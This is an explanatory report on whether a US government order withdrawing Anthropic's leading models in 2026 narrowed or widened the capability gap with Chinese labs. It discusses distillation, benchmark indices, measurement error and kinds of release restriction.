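# Do capability gaps between national AI efforts shift when a leading lab's model is withdrawn or restricted?

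## What the question asks and the background it needs

In June 2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off every foreign national from its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. Commentators then disagreed about whether the shutdown helped or hurt Chinese AI companies.

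The question arises whenever a country's best AI model is taken off the market (a withdrawal) or offered only to chosen users (a restricted release). In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as arguing that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states. If he is right, an official considering a restriction needs to know how much it would reduce that lead. This requires comparing the gap after the restriction with the gap that would have existed without it. The gap between American and Chinese models changes from month to month for many reasons, so if it shrinks after a withdrawal, the withdrawal is not necessarily the cause.

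### How labs build and sell a model

A frontier lab is a company whose models are at or near the highest general capability anyone has reached. It produces a model in a training run, a very large computation that adjusts billions or trillions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well. The first stage, pre-training, feeds the model an enormous quantity of text and other data, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model for particular kinds of work by showing it good examples and rewarding its successful attempts at tasks.

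Testing and safeguards add more time. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. So a model on sale in summer reflects choices about data, design and chips that its developers made in the winter or earlier. Moonshot, a Beijing lab, announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, about five weeks after the American order, so the order can have had very little effect on K3's quality. Moonshot's major releases come roughly six months apart, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which gives some idea of how long a change in circumstances might take to show.

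Outsiders compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as programming problems or science questions, with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Any single benchmark covers a narrow range of skills and stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Analysts usually convert gaps in scores into time. When 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts China about six and a half months behind, it means the best Chinese models now score about as well as American models did six and a half months ago.

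Most customers use an American frontier model without having a copy of it. The model runs in a data centre, and people reach it through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests and receive answers. Because the weights stay with the lab, the lab can end everyone's access within hours.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone may download and run them, and nobody can recall the copies. Epoch AI points out that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the American frontier remains closed. A withdrawal can therefore affect the American side of the comparison but hardly the Chinese side. Users still need the hardware to run a model they download. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper that models who gains when a developer holds a model back, gives the example of Kimi K3, which has 2.8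 trillion parameters and for which Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked accelerator chips. The paper proposes recording four dates for every model: when it is announced, when hosted access starts, when its weights are published, and when a given user can actually run it. K3's weights were published eleven days after its announcement, but a small company without the hardware may never be able to run it.

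### Learning from the leader

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model, often through its API, and trains a "student" model to produce similar answers. Labs do this openly with their own models; the Chinese lab DeepSeek published six small distilled models alongside R1 in January 2025. Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of distilling a competitor's models without permission. Moonshot has denied that K3 owes its performance to distillation. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it can bring a follower closer to the leader but cannot by itself put the follower ahead.

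Distillation is mostly used in post-training, which affects how soon the effects of losing it would appear. Lin interviewed Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution for *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Chan expects measures against distillation to slow the intermediate updates that Chinese labs release between flagship models. He thinks shortages of computing power affect the big pre-training runs behind the flagships more.

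A follower gets more from a leader than model outputs. An essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, compares Chinese labs to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. They can adopt efficiency gains that American labs have already proved, buy specialised training data months later at a fraction of the price, read about promising techniques, and in some cases steal. This is called fast-following, and much of it remains possible after a model is withdrawn. Withdrawal stops rivals from getting new outputs, but they can still read published research and still know that a model of that strength is possible.

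### The national frontier

A national AI effort is all the AI labs in one country. China's includes technology giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). These labs compete with one another, as the American labs do. Comparisons between countries use each country's national frontier, which is the most capable model from any of its labs at a given date.

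Comparisons between countries should use each country's best model, because it shows what the country can do and because users can switch if one lab's model disappears. A customer who wants the strongest American system would then take the next strongest, from a different company. A single lab's model therefore affects the national comparison only by the margin between it and the domestic runner-up. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. Removing Fable 5.2 at that point would have lowered the American score only to that of the best of those three.

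This reasoning is weaker when an order covers every lab in the country, and for particular skills, where the ranking can differ from the overall one. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* describes a finding that a Zhipu model matched the latest American models at detecting security bugs but trailed them in other areas.

### Why a withdrawal might help rivals, and why it might hurt them

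The argument that rivals gain starts with customers. People and companies who lose access to a model look for a replacement, and some choose a Chinese open-weight model because the US government cannot switch it off. The American lab loses revenue that pays for chips and researchers. Other American labs hesitate to release their own models because they are unsure what the government will permit. Chinese labs are not bound by the order and keep training, so after some months the gap between the two countries is smaller than it would have been.

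Many observers saw the first steps of this process in June. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that Zhipu responded to the shutdown by announcing an open release of its most advanced model, and that its shares rose. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, called the American industry "frozen in place", and Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, expected much of the world to lean, at the margin, towards Chinese open-weight models.

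Nearly all of this is evidence about who uses which model. Thorbecke herself wrote that the performance gap had been widening in 2026, but she argued that a lead is worth little if the world cannot get access to the technology. She may well be right, but that is a separate matter from capability. For lost customers to change what each country can build, enough money has to move with them to alter somebody's training runs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the link altogether on the American side. He wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #4* that keeping a model from the public does nothing to slow development and probably speeds it up a little, because it frees resources that had been serving customers.

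The argument that rivals lose from a withdrawal is that their engineers can no longer learn from the model. When the strongest American model goes offline, a Chinese lab can't collect its answers for post-training or compare its own model against it to find weaknesses. The lab has to rely on weaker models or on its own more expensive work, so its next releases come later or are less capable. Meanwhile, the American lab keeps its model in-house and continues building, so the gap holds steady or grows. ChinaTalk gives a hypothetical example in which fast-following is worth about six months of progress to Chinese labs, and American labs hold back every new model for six extra months. The Chinese labs then lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the balance may hardly change.

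Some evidence supports the middle of this chain. The Business Times, citing an unnamed source, reported that better defences against distillation were partly responsible for delaying Zhipu's GLM-5.5. But those defences covered models that were still on sale, and new chip restrictions arrived in the same month, so the report is weak evidence about the effect of withdrawal. ChinaTalk also assumes in its calculation that all the American labs hold back together. If only one does, Chinese labs can use the next best American model, and they lose only the difference between the two models' usefulness for distillation. The next best model limits the setback to the American national frontier in much the same way.

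A withdrawal could both send customers to rivals and deprive those rivals of a teacher model, whose outputs they use to train their own. Customers can switch within days, but the loss of the teacher takes months to affect a finished model, so the withdrawal could appear to help rivals in its first weeks and hurt them by the end of the year.

### The public gap and the underlying gap

Some of the disagreement arises because people mean different gaps. The public gap is the difference in capability between the best models from two countries that people outside the labs can use. The underlying gap is the difference between the best models the two countries' labs have built, released or not.

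In a hypothetical example, two countries, North and South, have AI models scored on a capability index where higher is better. North's leading lab sells a model that scores 150 and is testing one in-house that scores 155. A second lab in North sells a model that scores 148. South's best model on sale scores 143, and its best unreleased model scores 144. North's government then orders the model that scores 150 off the market.

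| | Before the order | The day after |
|---|---|---|
| North, best model on sale | 150 | 148 |
| South, best model on sale | 143 | 143 |
| Public gap | 7 | 5 |
| North, best model built | 155 | 155 |
| South, best model built | 144 | 144 |
| Underlying gap | 11 | 11 |

The public gap falls by two points at once because North's model is no longer counted, although South's labs have not improved. The underlying gap does not change at first. It can change only over the following months, if North's lab trains less than it would have done or if South's labs are slowed by losing the model they were learning from. Those changes also affect the public gap once the new models go on sale.

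Real labs keep models in reserve. Jacob Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a chart by the testing organisation METR that dates Anthropic's internal models by when most employees could use them. Between late February and late September 2026, the internal models were ahead of the public ones by about 5 index points on average, or 5.4 when he allowed for the weeks without Fable. The true gap was probably larger, because a model exists for some time before most employees can use it, and these figures cover only one company. In November, Madison Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources at or near the two companies. According to the summary in Business Today's *Stop training new models*, the companies' unreleased models are "far more" capable than their public ones, but that description is not a measurement.

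Chinese labs seem to hold their models back for less time than American labs do. ChinaTalk's essay therefore adds a personal estimate of two months to the American lead implied by public release dates. Nobody outside the labs can observe the underlying gap directly, so forecasters have to infer it from leaks and later releases.

### The order of work

Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Elon Musk predicted in June 2026 that a Chinese company would match Fable in early 2027, and that Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long". Scoring such a prediction requires deciding which test counts as a match and whether an unreleased model would qualify. Using it to judge the effect of the shutdown also requires estimating when the match would have come if Fable had stayed on sale. A forecaster can judge that effect in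 seven steps.

1. Measure the gap between the national frontiers as it stood before the restriction.
2. Establish exactly what the government or the lab restricted, for whom and for how long, and which of the two gaps that could move.
3. Estimate what rivals lose when they cannot use the leading model, allowing for the other models they can still learn from.
4. Estimate what the restriction costs the leader, and whether rivals have the chips and money to use the opening.
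5. Find out how fast rivals caught up after earlier releases, to get a base rate, meaning the usual speed in comparable cases.
6. Check the estimate against the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
7. Write the result down as a forecast with a date, a probability and a named measure, and score it when the date comes.

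## Measure the gap before the restriction

To tell whether a restriction changed the gap between two countries, a forecaster needs an estimate of the gap beforehand and of how wrong that estimate could be. Estimates from 2026 put China's best models from about one month to eight months behind America's. Much of the spread arises because analysts use different tests, compare different groups of models and apply different rules for deciding when one model has matched another.

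### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a good place to start because Epoch AI scores American and Chinese models on the same scale and keeps the scores up to date. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, but a model doesn't have to be tested on all of them. Epoch uses the results of models tested on the same benchmarks to compare how hard those benchmarks are, and these overlaps link the whole set. A model that does well on harder benchmarks gets a higher score.

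*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, adapts item response theory, a technique that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Every model has a capability, C. Every benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

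Epoch estimates all of these capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, by finding the values that best fit the scores it has collected. It reports each model's capability with a 90% interval, a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. It doesn't take into account who made a model, when, or with how much computing power. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

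### Turning points into months

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the highest score on the index has since risen in a nearly straight line by 14 points a year, or about 1.2 points a month. Dividing a gap in points by this monthly rate gives the gap in months.

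In Epoch AI's data from December 2025, the leading American model was Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, and the leading Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 145.3. At 14 points a year, the 8.7-point gap equals about 7.5 months. On a benchmark where Qwen3-Max scores 50%, Gemini 3 Pro should score 86% if the benchmark's slope is as steep as ARC-AGI's, and 67% if it is as gentle as WeirdML's.

Release dates provide a check on the conversion from points to months. The first American model to score above 145.3 was OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8 and came out on 16 April 2025, eight months before mid-December. The gap based on release dates is therefore within a month of the gap converted from points.

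They agree less well when progress speeds up or slows down. Before reasoning models, the frontier gained only 6 points a year, so 8.7 points would equal more than 17 months. A more fundamental objection to the conversion comes from an Effective Altruism Forum essay, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*. It compares the index to IQ, in that the statistical model's assumptions determine how far apart the scores lie, so ten points at one end of the scale may not mean the same improvement as ten points at the other. Counting back to a release date largely avoids this problem because it depends only on which model scored higher, not by how much.

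Epoch AI recalculates every score as new results arrive, so a model's score can change long after its release. o3 scored 144.2 in Epoch's data from October 2025, 146.8 in December and 147.3 the following May, although the model itself didn't change. Comparing one country's score from an old snapshot with the other's from a new one therefore gives a misleading gap. Gemini 3 Pro's score from December 2025 and Qwen3-Max's from September 2026 are 10.2 points apart, or almost nine months. Swapping the snapshot dates gives a gap of 7.8 points, or less than seven months.

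The gap is much steadier within a single snapshot. In the September 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 replace Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max as the national leaders for December 2025. The new leaders are 8.6 points apart, almost the same as the original estimate.

### Looking back and looking ahead

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, separates two questions that people often run together. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader first reached the level the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Published figures usually give the backward-looking gap, because anyone can calculate it from scores and dates that already exist. The forward-looking gap is a forecast, and it depends on assumptions about chips, talent and the pace of research.

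The two gaps are equal if both countries improve at the same steady rate, but the forward-looking gap is longer if the follower improves more slowly. For example, a country that is 8.7 points behind and gains 10 points a year needs more than ten months to reach a level the leader passed seven and a half months ago.

scaling01 calculated both gaps just after Kimi K3's announcement in mid-July 2026. K3's preliminary score lay between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from February and GPT-5.4 Pro from March, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 took Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, launched on 7 April, as the level to reach, and estimated its score at 161. The trend line through the best Chinese models reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, with a 90% range from late December to mid-June. Moonshot's own trend line gets there on 23 December 2026.

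scaling01 counts these lags from Mythos Preview's launch, which gives about 11 months for China as a whole and 8.6 for Moonshot. Counted from K3's announcement, the wait until March is less than eight months. A forecast should therefore say where its clock starts.

The choice between points and months also affects how a withdrawal changes the measured gap. In Epoch's September 2026 data, Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 5.2 points. If Fable 5 is removed, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro becomes the American leader and the gap drops to 4.4 points. The backward-looking gap in months stays the same, because GPT-5.4 Pro had already passed K3's level on 5 March. The immediate effect of a withdrawal on the public gap therefore has to be measured in points.

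### What the published estimates compare

Epoch's longest series measures how far Chinese models trail American ones. For each day since 2023, the gap is the time since the leading American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model available that day, with scores within one point of each other treated as equal. The gap peaked at 14 months because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024.

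Two government bodies run their own tests. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026). Epoch's separate calculation closely matches this result, with V4 Pro scoring 149.2 and GPT-5 scoring 150 in its September data.

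Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight and closed models on cyberattack skill alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The comparison uses 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks that a model has to break into and move through without help. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used other organisations' data, put open models four to eight months behind in general.

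| Source | Period or date | What it compares | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best American and Chinese models, ECI | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Best closed and open-weight models, ECI | 3 on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best closed and open-weight models, ECI | 4 on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | American frontier and DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's tests | About 8 |
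| AISI | July 2026 | Closed and open-weight models, cyber skills | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | American frontier and Kimi K3, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | American frontier and Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

All of these estimates describe the past, and nearly all cover only models that outsiders can use, so they measure the gap between publicly available models. They also can't be read in order as a history of that gap. For instance, CAISI's estimate of eight months in May and AISI's estimate of four to seven months in July come from different tests, and AISI's tests cover only cyber skills, so the two figures do not show that the gap narrowed between May and July.

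### Why the figures differ

Many people have measured GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released on 16 June 2026, so it shows how much the measured gap depends on the method. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives an overall result and one for cybersecurity, and quotes the developer's own description of the model's coding ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, on yaroslavvb's website, matches open models to earlier closed ones using the Artificial Analysis index. The table lists these alongside AISI's results and Epoch's scores.

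| Measure | American model at a similar level | Months before GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's description of its coding results | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Between 1 and 2, or less |
| Artificial Analysis index, from yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
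| ECI, from Epoch AI's scores | Just below Gemini 3 Pro | About 7 |

Every row describes the same model, so none of the variation reflects a real change in China's position. Part of it comes from differences in the skills tested. scaling01 calculates that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese labs do well at those. By that index, Kimi K3 was less than two months behind. But when the British and American institutes tested it for their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 never achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in 41 attempts, while the strongest models managed it in 20 on average. The institutes warn that K3's overall cyber score is less certain than other models' scores because it rests on that one benchmark.

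The ECI is less exposed to this problem because nobody sets the weights by hand, but it still depends on which benchmarks it includes. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* addresses this by rescoring models on software or mathematics alone. The broad index is the better choice for questions about national capability in general, while questions about cyberattacks call for a cyber measure throughout.

#### Tests that developers can prepare for

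Developers can train a model towards well-known public benchmarks, which raises its scores on them more than its general ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public and eight private benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. CAISI found a bigger discrepancy with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report. CAISI had committed to its own list of benchmarks before it saw any results.

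A model may trail the frontier by more on private tests than on public ones for reasons other than tuning. CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81% on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, and at 44% and 78% on PortBench, an unpublished software test. Tuning to the public test could produce this pattern, but GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model, scored nearly the same as DeepSeek on both tests, at 73% and 41%. PortBench may simply separate strong models from middling ones better. The developer's choice of which results to publish would also make a model look closer to the frontier. A forecaster can reasonably put more weight on private tests without attributing the whole difference to tuning.

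#### Open models and national frontiers

The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between China and the United States, although the first is often quoted as if it were the second. The two overlap because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. But the open group also includes American models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and it leaves out Chinese models that users can reach only through an API, as was the case with Qwen3-Max. Leaving out Qwen3-Max made almost no difference in December 2025, because another Alibaba model with published weights scored within a tenth of a point of it. Such omissions would matter a great deal if Chinese labs began to keep their best models closed.

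#### What counts as catching up

Epoch's figure of four months for early 2026 uses a generous rule. Epoch randomly resamples its benchmark results many times, rescores the models each time, and counts an open model as having plausibly caught up if it beats an earlier closed model in at least 5% of these trials. When Epoch requires the open model's main score to be higher, the average gap grows from four months to six. The average difference over the same period was 8 points, which at 14 points a year is nearly seven months. The same scores can therefore give a gap of four, six or nearly seven months, so a comparison across time has to use one rule.

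#### Jumps at each release

The frontier moves only when somebody releases a model, so the measured gap rises and falls even if both countries improve steadily. When Alibaba released Qwen3-Max on 24 September 2025, o3 was a little over five months old. By mid-December o3 was eight months old and no Chinese model had passed it, so the gap had grown by nearly three months just because time had passed.

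A new release can undo such a drift at once. DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024 and R1, its first major reasoning model, 25 days later. Epoch scores R1 6.6 points higher than V3. yaroslavvb finds the widest gap for open models, almost ten months, at V3, while *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest gap around R1. Both findings can be right, so it is better not to take a "before" figure from the week of a big release.

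#### A baseline for June 2026

A fair estimate of the gap between the national frontiers just before the order against Fable 5 is six to eight months. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, the best Chinese model in Epoch's later data was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which scored 8.9 points lower. At the usual rate of progress, that is 7.7 months. Measured by release dates, the gap is six months, because GPT-5.2 Pro had passed Qwen3.7-Max's level the previous December. CAISI's overall result for GLM-5.2 also gives six months. The Artificial Analysis index gives much lower figures, but they deserve less weight because the index covers a narrower set of skills.

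### The smallest shift anyone could see

In the September 2026 data, the 90% intervals are 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and 154.7 to 159.7 for Kimi K3. Each score could be off by about two and a half to three points in either direction, or two to three months of progress. Some models' scores are much less certain. In the December 2025 data, Qwen3-Max's interval ran from 139.8 to 153.2, which is more than 11 months of progress.

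The error in a gap combines the errors in the two scores. If those errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 4.1 points for Fable 5 and Kimi K3. The estimated gap between them is 5.2 points, or 4.4 months, but with that error it could be from about one to eight months.

Measuring the effect of a restriction requires the gap before and after it, and so four scores. With errors of the same size, the uncertainty in the change is about 5.7 points, or nearly five months. This is probably an overestimate, because the models share many benchmarks and some of the errors will cancel out. Even so, a change of less than about three months would be very hard to distinguish from noise. A one-month change would be only 1.2 points, too small to see in the index. The six-month loss in ChinaTalk's hypothetical would probably be visible.

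Averaging over a longer period gives a more precise estimate of the gap. Epoch's mean gap of 8 points between open and closed models from January to May 2026 has a 90% interval of 7 to 11, which is tighter than the range for Fable 5 and Kimi K3 alone. But over several months on each side of a restriction, other events can also change the gap, such as new chip controls or a large training run that was already under way.

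Ordinary variation between releases also makes a restriction's effect hard to detect. Epoch's trend line for 9 June 2026 stood at 162.0, with a 90% range of 158.9 to 166.9 for the next frontier model. A new leading American model could therefore have scored three points below the trend or almost five above it without anything unusual having happened. Those differences equal roughly two and a half and four months of progress, enough to hide a restriction's modest effect or be mistaken for one. To estimate effects of that size, a forecaster has to reason from causes rather than from the measured gap, starting with exactly what the restriction took away and from whom.

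## Establish what was restricted and which gap it can move

News reports use "restricted" for very different measures. A lab may refuse customers from one country, sell only to approved partners, cancel a launch or keep a model for its own staff. Some of these measures change which models the public can buy, while others change what rival labs can learn from or how fast the leading lab works. Those latter effects may not appear in comparisons of public models for months.

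### Exclusion by country or ownership

In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their API traffic from 9 July. China had never been on OpenAI's list of supported countries, so the company was enforcing an existing rule. Anthropic already refused customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are headquartered there. Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, said in a statement to a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic was the only frontier company with such a rule (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025).

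Neither measure changes the public gap, because customers elsewhere can still buy the model and testers can still score it. The underlying gap may widen later if Chinese labs lose outputs they would have trained on. How much they lose depends on enforcement. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Claude through overseas proxies.

### Release to chosen partners

In late June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to staff that the government would approve access customer by customer, and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. The government then cleared the model, as Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reported, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July.

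The two-week delay had no visible effect on the public gap, because the best American model on sale would have been about as capable without the delay. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, at 161.1 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had been selling since April, at 161.7.

A partner release lets a few people outside the lab use a model that ordinary customers can't buy, so it is unclear whether the model should count towards the public gap. The simplest rule is to count a model once any customer can buy it, and to record partner releases separately. Epoch's list of record-setting models fits this rule. It goes from GPT-5.4 Pro in March to GPT-5.5 Pro in April, and leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations.

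The choice of which models to compare matters more for particular skills. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers in November. In testing, the model had found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Comparing only publicly available models leaves it out and so understates what American labs can do in cybersecurity.

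### Shelved releases and models kept in-house

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short in safety tests. Because the model had never been on sale, shelving it left the public gap unchanged, when a release would have widened it. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so its customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new flagship. OpenAI still had the shelved model, so the underlying gap was unchanged except for any effect of the staff time spent on repairs.

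A lab can also keep a model, or one use of it, for itself. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's researchers were using Fable and a stronger related model, Mythos, to automate much of their work on new models. Outsiders could buy Fable, but Anthropic's safeguards stopped them from using it to develop frontier AI. The company hid these safeguards at first and disclosed them after an outcry. It said it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to erode America's advantage.

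Of these measures, this one is the most likely to widen the underlying gap, because the leading lab's research speeds up while its rivals, including American ones, can't use the same tool. The public gap doesn't reflect this, because Fable gets the same benchmark scores whether or not customers may use it to build a competitor.

| Restriction | Case | Public gap | Underlying gap | Rivals' access | Pace of research |
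|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By country or ownership | OpenAI, July 2024; Anthropic, September 2025 | No change | May widen slowly | Reduced, with leaks | May slow at rival labs |
| Chosen partners only | GPT-5.6, June 2026 | May grow later than planned | No immediate change | Delayed | Little change |
| Shelved release | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | May grow later than planned | No immediate change | None to that model | Some time lost to repairs |
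| Internal use only | Mythos, June 2026 | Misses the internal model | May widen | None | May speed up at the leading lab |
| Withdrawal from sale | Fable 5, June 2026 | Falls at once by the margin over the runner-up | No immediate change | Ends for that model | Depends on lost revenue and freed chips |

None of these measures limits what a lab may build. A cap on computing power, or a ban on using AI to automate AI research, would slow development and so directly affect the underlying gap.

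### The runner-up rule

A simple subtraction gives the effect of withdrawing one lab's model:

fall in the national frontier = score of the withdrawn model − score of the best domestic model still on sale

If the withdrawn model was not the national leader, the frontier doesn't fall at all.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Two days later, Epoch scored it at 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. Withdrawing Fable 5.2 then would have lowered the American frontier by five points, or about 4.3 months of progress at 14 points a year. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Zvi's *AI #195* reports that it matched Fable 5.2 on the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also describes the two as Epoch's top models. So an order against Fable 5.2 would have set the American frontier back by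 more than four months on 16 November, but hardly at all on 18 November.

The 4.3-month figure can also mislead because Fable 5.2 was about six points above Epoch AI's trend line. That line, fitted in September, had reached only 168 by mid-November, and without Fable 5.2 the American frontier would still have been roughly where the trend predicted. The comparison is approximate because the November scores come from a later snapshot.

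The choice of index also changes the answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60 points. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same index, so Google was the runner-up before 17 November, five points behind. GPT-6.2 Astra scored three points below Fable 5.2, so withdrawing Fable 5.2 would still have modestly lowered the top available score on this index.

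The model that leads overall may not lead on a particular skill. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's general index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but that Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. Withdrawing Fable 5.1 at that point would not have changed the general frontier, but it could have lowered the software engineering frontier by up to three points.

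Mixing snapshots would distort this margin too. Subtracting Lee's figure of 166 for GPT-6 Astra from Fable 5.2's November score of 174 would give eight points instead of five.

The rule assumes that the runner-up stays on sale and that other labs keep to their release plans, but in June they didn't. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, link OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 to pressure from the same administration that had acted against Anthropic. A government's worries about one model can easily extend to another lab's model of similar strength. In late November, an order covering both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would have brought back the five-point loss, since GPT-6 Astra would have been the best model left. A forecaster should therefore estimate the loss from an order against one lab and from one against the top two, and give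 each order a probability.

### How long labs hold models before release

Release dates understate the American lead if American labs hold finished models for longer than Chinese labs do. The correction is simple:

lead by completion date = lead by release date + American holding time − Chinese holding time

Suppose an American lab finishes a model on 1 January and starts selling it on 1 April, and a Chinese lab finishes an equally capable model on 1 October and starts selling it on 1 November. The models are finished nine months apart but released seven months apart, because the American lab holds its model for three months and the Chinese lab holds its model for one. ChinaTalk's two-month adjustment implies the same difference in holding time.

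There is little evidence on how long labs hold finished models before release. The seven months between GPT-4's pre-training and its release are a poor guide, because much of that time went into finishing the model. Brinton's 5-point lead for Anthropic's internal models equals a little over four months at the usual rate of progress, which is twice ChinaTalk's adjustment. The two figures are compatible if Chinese labs hold their models for about two months, or if Anthropic holds its models longer than other American labs do.

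Chinese holding times may also be growing. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that Z.ai ran security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. If such reviews become normal, the correction will shrink.

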